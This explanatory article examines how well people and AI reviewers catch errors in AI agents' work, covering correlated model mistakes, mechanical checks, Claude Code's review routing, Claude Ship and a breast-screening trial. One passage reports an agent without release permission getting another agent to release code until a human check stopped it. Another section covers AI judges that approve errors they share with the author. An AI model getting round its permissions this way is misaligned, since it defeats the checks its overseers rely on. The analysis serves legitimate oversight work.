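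A company could measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting a known number of errors in its agents' work and counting how many the reviewers find. Airport security uses this method, adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage to keep screeners alert and see how many they find. The company would have to remove every planted error before releasing the work. If reviewers found 9 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate would be about 45 percent, though with so few errors the true rate could be from 26 to 66 percent. With 100 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to between 36 and 55 percent. Utah could try this in Doctronic's first phase by adding unsafe renewals for invented patients to the physicians' queue. The measured rate would be too high if planted errors were easier to spot than real ones. The doctors' trials used planted errors only to measure reviewers,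 so they don't show that planting errors makes reviewers more careful.

Reviewers would also benefit from learning how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found somewhat better results in studies that told participants whether they had been right. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. Because the reanalysis compares different studies, other differences between them could explain these findings. Feedback is easy to give when a test fails within minutes, but a lawyer may wait years to learn that a contract clause was defective, and peer reviewers may never find out whether they were right about a paper.

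Some popular remedies have weaker support. According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing radiologists the probability of each AI output, teaching them how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing people either the AI's confidence or its explanations. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Dividing a task between people and AI was associated with better results on both measures, but these findings also come from comparing different studies.

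The simplest change is to limit reviewers' workload. Fagan kept his sessions to two hours, and the decline among Anthropic's testers suggests that reviewers who approve things frequently may need a stricter limit. Anthropic's published figures don't show whether a break would restore a tester's attention. A limit would be expensive. If each answer takes four and a half minutes to check, a reviewer working four hours a day can check about 53, and a company whose agents produce 1,000 answers a day would need 19 reviewers.

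## Whether AI reviewers miss the same errors as AI authors

A company that can't spare 19 people could have an AI reviewer, which doesn't get tired, check its 1,000 daily answers. Monperrus's plan relies on such a reviewer, but Osmani fears that it may miss the same errors as the AI author. A model that doesn't recognize a piece of code as unsafe may write it and later approve it in review.

### How much a second check adds

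Suppose one reviewer misses a share *p* of the errors and another misses a share *q*. Then

share that both miss = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's misses don't help predict the other's, and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. The first term is the share of errors that two independent reviewers would both miss, and the second adds the overlap due to correlation.

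In the earlier example of two checks that each miss 20 percent of errors, 4 percent escape both when ρ is 0, and 12 percent do when ρ is 0.5. That correlation halves the benefit of the second check, from 16 percentage points to 8. A less skilled reviewer can therefore be the better choice if its misses are independent of the first check's. One that misses 40 percent of errors would leave 8 percent uncaught.

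The formula also works for an author and a reviewer. Suppose an agent gets 5 percent of items wrong, and the reviewer has blind spots that cover 20 percent of items. If the errors and blind spots are unrelated, 1 percent of items are released with an error. With a correlation of only 0.2, 2.7 percent are, and the reviewer's catch rate on this agent's errors falls from 80 percent to about 45 percent. A company that had measured the reviewer on another author's errors would not expect this drop.

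### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate programmers write several versions of a program from one specification, and the computer uses the output that most versions agree on. With three versions, two can outvote a faulty third, provided no two fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether 27 independently prepared versions of one program would fail independently. Each version went through a million automated tests, and many failed on the same inputs in the same way, according to the engineering writer Jack Ganssle. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, though only for the problem they had studied. A follow-up paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software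 experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), reported that the individual versions were extremely reliable, so careless programming doesn't explain the shared failures, and some parts of the problem were probably hard for everyone.

Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that more experiments can't fully settle the matter for very reliable programs. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs, independence implies that they fail together once in 100 million. A tester would need about 300 million runs without a joint failure to be reasonably confident that joint failures are that rare.

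N-version programming was also expensive, because each version cost about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap, and that people have begun experimenting with them. But two copies of one model have had exactly the same training, unlike Knight and Leveson's programmers, who were different people.

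### How often language models err alike

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

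These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, so they are not values of ρ, which depends on how often both are wrong together. A reviewer needs to avoid both problems, but a shared wrong answer is harder to notice because the reviewer has no reason to object to an answer it would have given itself. A reviewer that would have made a different mistake still disagrees with the author and may flag the answer.

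Kim and colleagues had models mark one another's answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given. It also underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. A less accurate model reviewing a more accurate one's work could therefore raise many false alarms and still approve the mistakes they share.

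Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. Across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even though the comparison included only models from different developers. Nine models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

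Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting does not reveal which models were right.

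### Models reviewing AI-written code

Reviewing someone's work is quite different from answering exam questions. *Secure Coding with AI* (Belozerov, Barclay and Sami, 2025) came closer to real review by using code from conversations that developers had shared online. The developers had written some of the code, and GPT models had written the rest. The researchers ran 2,315 snippets through static scanners, which search code for known dangerous patterns, and confirmed 56 security flaws by hand. They then asked three newer models to find and repair the flaws.

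| | Flaws found in human code (25) | Flaws found in AI code (31) | Flaws repaired in human code | Flaws repaired in AI code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 84% | 88% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 74% | 84% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76% | 84% | 76% | 81% |

Belozerov and colleagues conclude that models are slightly better at finding flaws in human-written code than in AI-written code. Together, the models found 83 percent of the flaws in human code and 81 percent in AI code. The two GPT models did better on human code and Claude did better on AI code, but a single flaw changes each model's score by three or four points. The gap was far wider a year earlier, when GPT-4o found 8 of 10 flaws in human code but only 10 of 22 in AI code. The researchers caution that the newer models may have seen the dataset or an early version of the paper in training.

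The AI code came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so none of the three models reviewed its own work. The study therefore can't show whether, for example, Claude misses its own errors. According to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), models have found unknown flaws in human code that experts had already searched, and there is "every reason to expect" the same for generated code. The paper doesn't present this expectation as a measured result.

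The flaw-by-flaw results in *Secure Coding with AI* make it possible to calculate ρ for pairs of reviewers. GPT-5 missed 12 of the 56 flaws and Claude missed 11. If their misses had been independent, they would have had two or three in common, but they had seven, which gives a ρ of about 0.5. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 it is about 0.67, and for GPT-4.1 and Claude about 0.71. In this small sample, choosing a reviewer from another company didn't reliably make the misses more independent. Adding Claude to GPT-5 would still have cut the missed flaws from 12 to 7.

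All three models missed the same six flaws, all of which the scanners had flagged. The comparison is unfair to the models, because the researchers only looked for flaws in code that a scanner had flagged. The study therefore leaves out any flaw that a model could detect but a scanner couldn't.

### Catch rates and false alarms

A reviewer could catch every error by objecting to everything, so its catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of correct items it flags. Belozerov and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, but all three models reported extra problems in every file. Their own account of the study, *Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, describes a harmless line that wrote a message to an error log. The models reported several kinds of vulnerability in it.

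*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) gives both rates for AI reviewers of translated mathematics. The reviewers compared statements in ordinary mathematical language with their translations into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The table shows the results for one set of 289 wrong translations and 182 correct ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong translations caught | Correct translations flagged |
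|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one at a time | 90% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5, 16 at a time | 84% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one at a time | 75% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 16 at a time | 70% | 11% |
| AI reviewers plus mechanical checks | 98% | 45% |

GPT-5.5 caught a similar share, 87 and 91 percent, in two other sets. These rates are well above most of the human rates in the previous section, though the tasks have little in common. Both models also missed more when they had to judge 16 translations at once, so overload can make AI reviewers less reliable too.

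Most of the translations in this set were wrong, whereas in ordinary work most items would be right. If 50 of 1,000 items were wrong and the rates stayed the same, GPT-5.5 would let about 5 errors through and flag 212 items, of which 167 were fine. The combined checks would let about one error through but flag 477 items, so a person or another check would have to go through nearly half the work.

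Companies that sell AI reviewers tend to publish incomplete data on the reviewers' mistakes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* states that engineers mark less than 1 percent of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. Engineers may ignore a doubtful finding without marking it, and the figure doesn't cover bugs the reviewer missed.

AI reviewers often repair the errors they find, and these repairs can add new ones. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), researchers had four Claude models write code, then fix the problems that a separate reviewing model reported. The fixes introduced new vulnerabilities in 15 to 22 percent of cases, which the researchers found by rerunning static scanners. Opus 4.8 wrote the most secure first drafts but didn't produce the most secure code after repairs.

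### A fresh start or a different model

Supporters of AI review can argue that a company can make the reviewer more independent even if models share mistakes. The simplest way is to give it a fresh context, with the request and the finished work but none of the author's reasoning. This should help with mistakes that arose during the job, such as losing track of an instruction after several hours, but it can't supply knowledge that the model never had.

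In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) makes this objection to the Claude Code team's process, in which several Claude agents look for bugs and vote on what they find. In his tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. He therefore has another company's model review each change after Claude does. His logs show 51 of these second reviews between 20 September and 27 October, and 29 of them found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a customer's refund twice after a payment system timed out.

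It seems right to treat these numbers as paddo does, as "a signal, not a benchmark." The 57 percent is a share of the 51 reviews, not of changes. The 29 reviews that found serious bugs covered only about ten changes, and one change accounts for 12 of them. He sometimes altered the code between the two reviews, so some of the bugs weren't in the code Claude reviewed. Claude also decided which of the second model's findings were real, and rejected about one in four. Most importantly, paddo didn't have Claude review the same changes a second time. A second review by Claude might have found some of the bugs too, so we can't tell how many were found because of the change of model.

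### Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement

Tests, scanners and proofs check work more independently, because their results don't depend on whether a model finds it convincing. Mei and Douglas combine these checks with AI reviewers and human decisions in a pipeline that translates the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work, into Lean.

Lean checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the agent that wrote it. But it only confirms that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. If an agent gets a sign wrong while translating the statement, Lean can accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

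The pipeline includes several checks meant to prevent this. Agents first list the equations in a chapter and write each one as a Lean statement. A model then compares the statement with the original. Another model, which can't see the comments in the code, translates the Lean back into plain English, and a judge compares that English with the source. Next, an ordinary program picks sample numbers and calculates both sides of the equation to see whether they match. After agents have written a proof, a last check swaps the theorem's conclusion for a meaningless one and runs the same proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, usually because the theorem's assumptions contradict one another and anything follows from a contradiction.

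This last check caught an error that every AI reviewer in the comparison had accepted. The source listed an infinite set of points in order of their distance from zero, but the Lean version ordered them by one coordinate, which is impossible for those points. This made the assumptions contradictory. Any statement can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so Lean correctly accepted the proof even though it did not establish the intended result.

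At each stage, every statement must either pass the checks or go on a list with the reason it failed. Auditing agents correct simple mistakes on that list and rerun the checks. Experts handle the rest, such as choosing between two conventions for a definition or deciding whether the source has a misprint. Only a person can approve a statement that has failed a check.

This arrangement let the team complete about 1,000 entries with two person-months of work. Of the library's 8,833 numbered equations, 1,142 had a complete proof, but only 641 had passed verification. At least 501 therefore had a proof that Lean accepted but no confirmation that the theorem matched the source. The 98 percent catch rate may be somewhat inflated, because Mei and Douglas developed their checks on this library and built part of the test set from its past errors.

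### When the specification is wrong

A mechanical check compares the work with a specification, so it can't help if the specification is wrong or incomplete. Suppose the agent fixing the invoice in the first section misunderstands which date the customer wants. If it also writes the test, the code will pass even though both are wrong. Knight and Leveson's method had the same limit, since all 27 versions followed one specification.

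Tests also miss requirements that nobody thought to specify. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes an experiment in which attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that had passed all their functional tests. The tests had checked whether the programs did what users needed, but not whether they could resist an attack.

An independent check can sometimes expose a bad specification. One problem in Mei and Douglas's comparison was a false mathematical claim translated perfectly into Lean. The AI reviewers accepted it, which was correct as a judgment of whether the translation was faithful. The numerical check flagged it after trying actual values and finding a counterexample. In that set of problems, the numerical check flagged 41 statements that the set's creators had labelled correct, and experts found a real defect in every one. But the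 check only tests sample points, so it can miss an equation that fails at a few isolated values, and it can't handle most definitions or infinite sums.

Few professions can check their work as thoroughly as mathematicians and programmers can. Software can confirm that a case cited in a legal brief exists and that a quotation matches the judgment, but not that the argument is sound. It can check that a dose is within the permitted range, but not whether the patient still needs the drug. For questions like these, an AI reviewer is often the only automated check available, so this is where its independence from the AI author matters most.

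In Utah, for example, a language model will check Doctronic's work once physicians see only a sample of renewals. Nobody has published how often that model would detect Doctronic's mistakes. The company could measure this by running the model on renewals that physicians already reviewed in the pilot's first phase, without showing it their verdicts, and counting how many it flags among those the physicians objected to.

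## Whether the cases that need an expert can be picked out in advance

Experts have limited time and AI reviewers miss errors, so most organisations that use agents will release some work that no expert has read. Osmani, GitLab and the Claude Code team all assume that an organisation can choose this work sensibly before anyone examines it closely.

### When a review pays for itself

In money terms, a review is worthwhile when

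error probability × catch rate × cost of the error > cost of the review.

Suppose a review costs $50 and catches 60 percent of errors, and each missed error costs $5,000. If an item has a 2 percent chance of containing an error, reviewing it prevents an average loss of $60, so the review is worth the money. At 1 percent, the review costs more than the $30 it saves on average. The break-even point is about 1.7 percent. It would rise to about 7 percent if reviewers caught only 14 percent of errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught.

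The rule fails when the estimated risk is wrong. Suppose a company estimates that each of 1,000 items has a 1 percent chance of containing an error, and releases them without review, expecting a net saving of $20,000. If the true risk is 4 percent, reviewers would have prevented 24 errors costing a total of $120,000. The reviews would have cost $50,000, so skipping them lost the company $70,000. Overestimating the risk costs less, because an unnecessary review wastes at most $50.

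Even a correct average can mislead if the risk varies between items. The 1,000 items would average 1 percent if 950 of them carried a risk of 0.5 percent and the other 50 a risk of 10.5 percent. Reviewing everything would waste money, but each review of the 50 riskier items would prevent an average loss of $315.

The rule also assumes that money can make up for the harm. It treats a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $5 million the same as a 1 percent chance of losing $5,000. A large company can absorb many of the smaller losses, but the larger one might close a small firm. If the harm is a death, savings on other cases don't compensate the victim. A few thousand past cases are also too few to confirm such a small probability. For irreversible harm, it makes more sense to require review for a whole type of case than to rely on an estimate for each one.

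When engineers can undo an error quickly, fewer reviews are worth their cost. If they can switch off a faulty feature within minutes, the error might cost $200 instead of $5,000. A $50 review would then pay only if the chance of an error were above 42 percent.

### How the Claude Code team routes changes

The Claude Code team depends heavily on quick repairs of this kind. Claude writes about 90 percent of the product's code, and Wang and coauthors explain that the team has moved most of the reading to machines. Each change goes through eight steps:

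1. Before anyone submits the change, Claude runs the tests and builds the program, and a second agent reads the change in a fresh context.
2. Once the pull request is open, automatic tests run on every platform. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. Only findings with enough votes appear as comments, in order of severity.
4. A separate AI review looks for security problems. The change can't merge until the author has fixed every finding from both reviews or given a reason for leaving it.
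5. A classifier reads the change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it.
6. The tests run again on the latest version of the code with the change added, in case two changes that work separately break something together.
7. The new feature usually goes to Anthropic's employees first, behind a switch known as a flag. It then reaches users in stages.
8. The author and an engineer on weekly duty watch for trouble. They can turn off the flag, repair the code or undo the change.

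The Japanese technology site @IT summarises how the classifier in the fifth step sorts changes:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching and the auto-updater | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

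A second classifier can still send a change to another person for an opinion when the tiers would let it through. Some parts of the code always need a person. paddo lists billing and the auto-updater among them, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. According to AI Engineer (2026), the owners of the system prompt, which contains Claude's standing instructions, must approve any changes to it.

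The low-risk examples are mostly changes that would do little harm or that the team could switch off quickly, and have little to do with how likely a change is to contain a bug. Routing by potential harm is easier because anyone can see that a change touches billing, while finding out whether it contains a bug is the reviewer's job. But the location of a change is only a rough guide to the harm it could do. A small edit to shared code can break features elsewhere, and a feature flag doesn't protect against any part of the change that takes effect outside it.

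Other professions can use similar rules to some extent. A clinic could require a physician for every renewal of a heart drug, and some breast-screening programmes use AI risk scores to decide how many radiologists read a scan. But nothing in a renewal request would reveal that a patient's depression has slowly worsened if the patient doesn't mention it. Lawyers face a further difficulty because they can't simply withdraw a contract once both sides have signed it.

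### Merges, reverts and a night of fifty reviews

From June to September 2026, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, total reverts would have risen by 20 percent, so the team may still have had more bad changes to deal with.

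The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that nobody has independently checked these figures. Even if the figures are accurate, a revert rate can miss bugs that engineers have found as well as those nobody has noticed. An engineer may fix a bug with a second change or turn off its flag instead of reverting the original change, and the team's process encourages both. September's changes had been in use for only a few weeks when the team published its figures in mid-October. If agents split their work into smaller changes, the reverted share could fall without any improvement in quality.

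The models and tests may also have improved over those months, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the review process. The published figures combine changes that two people approved with changes that nobody read. A separate revert rate for the low-risk tier would be much better evidence of whether the classifier works.

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has published more detailed figures, but they are hard to interpret too. According to Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now*, Intercom approves more than 19 percent of its pull requests without a human reviewer. In its backend code, it reverts 0.53 percent of AI-written changes and 5.39 percent of human-written ones. These rates compare authors rather than reviewers, and engineers may give agents the easier changes. Intercom also notes that a person had approved every change that caused a past outage. But if people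 approved every change at the time, that would be true however good the reviewers were.

The Claude Code team has described a failure in which a change to an internal tool went through more than 50 rounds of AI review and repair in one night. The team traced the code that the reviewer kept flagging and found that about 59 percent of it had been there since the first review. The reviewer was finding a few more old problems each time. A single AI review that reports only a few problems is therefore weak evidence that a change has only a few, yet low-risk changes can merge once the automated reviews have no open findings.

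The team responded by changing its rules for repeat reviews. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. According to @IT, the share of internal changes that passed after one round of review and repair rose from 65 to 78 percent, and the share that needed five or more fell from 8.9 to 1.5 percent. A reviewer that reported fewer problems would produce the same improvement, so the team also measures how many known bugs the reviewer finds in a collection of past changes that caused incidents or that engineers reverted.

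InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team's engineers want a circuit breaker before they let more changes merge without a person. It would automatically require more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. For now, the engineers have to notice the rise on a dashboard and tighten the rules themselves.

A circuit breaker would have to distinguish a real rise in reverts from chance variation. A team that normally reverts 20 of its 1,000 weekly changes would see between about 11 and 29 reverts in most weeks by chance alone. A breaker set to trip at 25 would trip in about one normal week in six. A much higher threshold would make it slow to react to a moderate rise.

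In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, estimates that the company's current automated checks would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website. That is a real improvement, because these bugs had all escaped the checks in place at the time. But the other two-thirds would have escaped again unless a person or a later safeguard had stopped them.

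### Claude Ship and its observe-only mode

In March 2026, when Anthropic released its AI code reviewer to customers, it said that approving a change was "still a human call," according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. On 23 November it launched Claude Ship, which can approve changes itself. Claude Ship has three agents. The first, Code Review, looks for bugs. PR Steward repairs failed tests and responds to comments, but it can't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals follows a policy the customer's team has written in ordinary language, and either approves the change or sends it to a person.

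A change can go from pull request to merged code without a person touching it if the team's policy allows this and GitHub's automatic merging is on, according to The Tech Portal. Spargo reports in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* that teams can also decide whether a change's author counts as one of the required human approvers. A customer therefore has to write its own version of the Claude Code team's risk tiers, perhaps without that team's collection of past incidents or its staged releases.

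Anthropic warns that the service "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues," according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. Anthropic recommends that most customers start Claude Approvals in observe-only mode, in which the agent reports what it would have decided while people continue to approve changes.

A useful measure from these reports is how many of the changes Claude would have approved were sent back by a human reviewer because of a real defect. The overall rate of agreement between Claude and the reviewers is close to useless, because if 2 percent of changes were defective, a tool that approved everything would agree with a perfect reviewer 98 percent of the time. Reviewers should decide before they see Claude's verdict, to limit automation bias. They will also miss some defects, so the team should track changes for some weeks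 after merging them.

Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* reports that eligible large customers can claim at least $10,000 in Claude Ship credits, which expire after 30 days. A month may be long enough for a company that merges thousands of wording changes to draw conclusions about them, but it is unlikely to include enough changes to a payments system to support any conclusion about that kind of change.

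Anthropic's security team tests its new AI reviewers in a similar "shadow mode," in which a person must approve their comments. According to Clinton, team members also try to slip malicious changes past the reviewers. Watching how the reviewers handle ordinary changes can't replace this test, because an attacker would make a dangerous change look routine.

An agent can also get around the rules without an attacker. Clinton describes an agent that investigated incidents but had no permission to release code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to release a fix. A human check stopped this. Organisations therefore need to keep agents from changing or avoiding the rules that decide when their work goes to a person. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) mentions one such protection, which is that the command developers use to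 try Claude Ship does not commit pending edits to files that set rules, such as the reviewer's instructions.

### Setting a release threshold

A team in observe-only mode has to decide when it has observed enough. Cho and Sun (2026) work this out in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* for pipelines in which one model writes an answer and a second model scores it between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the organisation releases the answer. Otherwise the first model revises it. If the answer still falls short after a fixed number of rounds, an expert takes over the task.

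The second model may give a wrong answer a high score, so a high threshold alone guarantees nothing. Cho and Sun have experts judge a batch of answers before the organisation releases any:

1. The organisation chooses the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, say 5 percent, and a few possible thresholds.
2. It runs the pipeline on trial tasks, with a randomly chosen threshold for each one. Whenever an answer reaches the threshold, an expert marks it right or wrong.
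3. For each combination of threshold and round limit, it counts the answers that passed (*R*) and the errors among them (*B*). It then calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were 5 percent, which is P(Binomial(*R*, 0.05) ≤ *B*).
4. It approves a combination only if this probability is very small. The standard is stricter than for a single test, because trying many combinations gives an unsafe one more chances to pass by luck.
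5. It uses the approved combination that releases the most answers. If it can't approve any, experts handle everything.

In Cho and Sun's case study, the method guarantees, with 90 percent confidence, that the error rate among released answers is no higher than 5 percent. With the study's settings and all ten rounds allowed, 88 answers without an error would be enough to approve a threshold. If one answer were wrong, it would take 128.

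The case study used 8,495 questions about company financial reports, such as how fast a division's service sales grew in a given year. The first model's accuracy rose from 54 percent to 89 percent after ten rounds, so releasing every answer would still have exceeded the 5 percent error limit. Releasing only answers that scored at least 0.90 or 0.95 for several rounds in a row would have exceeded it too, with error rates between 5.7 and 8.2 percent.

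With 1,000 expert judgements, Cho and Sun's method released only 2.5 percent of answers on average, because in 27 of 30 repetitions it couldn't approve any combination. With 5,000 judgements it released 24 percent, and about 1.2 percent of those were wrong. If an error costs $5,000 and a review costs $50, that error rate is low enough to release the answers unread. But if judging an answer takes an expert as long as handling a question, the organisation would have to process about 20,000 more questions to recover the time spent on the judgements. A large bank might do that within months, but few law firms have so many similar questions.

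The number of judgements needed depends mainly on the quality margin, the gap between the error rate an organisation will accept and the pipeline's true error rate. In a simulation where the highest acceptable error rate was 10 percent, a pipeline with a true rate of 5 percent needed 600 judgements for a 90 percent chance of reaching its automation target, while one with a true rate of 9 percent needed 16,300.

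Chance variation explains the difference. In 1,000 answers, the first pipeline would make about 50 errors, far fewer than the 100 expected from a pipeline at the limit. The second would make about 90, and a pipeline at the limit could easily make that few by chance. The chance variation in an error rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so halving the margin requires about four times as many judgements. Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this, however it chooses which answers to show the experts.

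An error rate can be well below the limit and still not leave enough margin for approval. On a set of harder questions, about 1.5 percent of answers were wrong under the strictest combination, against a limit of 5 percent. Even with 800 judgements, the method never approved that combination in 30 repetitions.

Results on the harder questions also suggest that an organisation could treat the need for revision as a sign that an answer should go to an expert. Among answers that scored at least 0.90 on the first attempt, 13 percent were wrong, compared with 25 percent of those that first reached that score after revision. Revision was no longer a warning sign when the threshold was a perfect score, since only 2 of the 238 answers that reached it after revision were wrong.

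The guarantee holds only while the models and the mix of tasks stay the same, so a company that updates its model has to collect new judgements. It also applies to the average released answer, so errors could still be common in a small group of tasks. Cho and Sun took correct answers from a published dataset, which they corrected with AI help, instead of having live experts judge the answers. Experts would miss some errors, which would make a pipeline look safer than it is. They may also disagree about what counts as an error, as the physicians in Utah did about renewals.

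### Auditing work that nobody read

Once an organisation starts releasing work unread, it can estimate the error rate by having experts check a random sample. If they check 300 items and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent, because a 1 percent error rate would produce an error-free sample of that size only 4.9 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

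This assumes that the auditors notice every error. The last column shows the limit if they catch only 60 percent.

| Items checked, no errors found | Highest likely error rate, perfect auditors | Highest likely error rate, 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 16% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

If perfect auditors found three errors in 300 items, the most likely error rate would be 1 percent, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6 percent. That range includes the 1.7 percent at which review starts to pay for itself in the first example, so the company would have to check more items before deciding.

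An audit applies only to the period and the mix of cases it covers. If 270 of the 300 items were wording changes and 30 were payment changes, the error rate for payment changes could still be as high as 9.5 percent. A company that worries about payment changes has to sample them separately. Results for one model also don't apply to its replacement, so a company that audits 50 items a month and changes its model every two months will never have more than 100 results for any one model.

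Anthropic audits its automated approvals with what Clinton calls a "risk-weighted sample," in which people check risky changes more often than safe ones. This probably finds more errors per hour than a random sample would. But the sample's error rate will overstate the overall rate unless the team corrects for how often it picked each kind of change.

In medicine, an audit after release may come too late for the patients whose cases were wrong. If Doctronic's system renewed 1,000 prescriptions in a month during the third phase of Utah's pilot, the minimum 5 percent sample would contain 50 of them. Even if physicians found no errors in those 50, the true error rate for that month could be almost 6 percent. To show with the same confidence that dangerous renewals happen less than once in 10,000, physicians would have to check about 30,000 renewals without finding a dangerous one, which is 120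 times the number of patients in the pilot's first phase.

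## What happened to quality where expert review was shortened

A Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women provides the best evidence on what happens when experts do less of the scan reading, because screening programmes examine enough women to measure rare errors and cancer registries later record many of the tumours that radiologists missed. Studies of medical guidelines, software and scientific papers have mostly measured whether people accepted the work.

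### One radiologist instead of two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned women either to this standard or to a procedure in which AI determined how many radiologists would read each scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the early results.

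In the AI group, a commercial program, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest, about 92 percent of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. Transpara also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists were told to read each scan before turning the marks on.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
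|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial's main outcome, shown in the last row, was interval cancers, which are found after a clear scan, either before the next screening or within two years. They are the nearest equivalent to escaped errors, although most were probably not visible on the earlier scan. *AI-assisted mammograms pick up more cancers and reduce later diagnoses* (McDonald) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers on the previous scan.

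The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 percent in interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 percent fewer interval cancers in the AI group. The true effect could plausibly be anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the procedure passed narrowly. The trial is good evidence that dropping most second readings didn't cause a large increase in missed cancers. It doesn't establish that AI reduced them, although McDonald's headline suggests it did.

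The trial needed about 100,000 women and two years of follow-up for this, because fewer than two women in a thousand develop an interval cancer.

### What the extra cancers mean

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in that group before the next screening. The other 65 might have appeared at the next screening or later, in which case finding them early probably helped the women. But some might never have caused symptoms, and in that case the women had treatment they didn't need.

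Hernström and colleagues found the types of cancer somewhat reassuring. Each group had only three low-grade in situ cancers, early growths that haven't invaded the surrounding tissue and are often harmless, and the AI group had more of several aggressive types. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I cancers, which usually grow slowly. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

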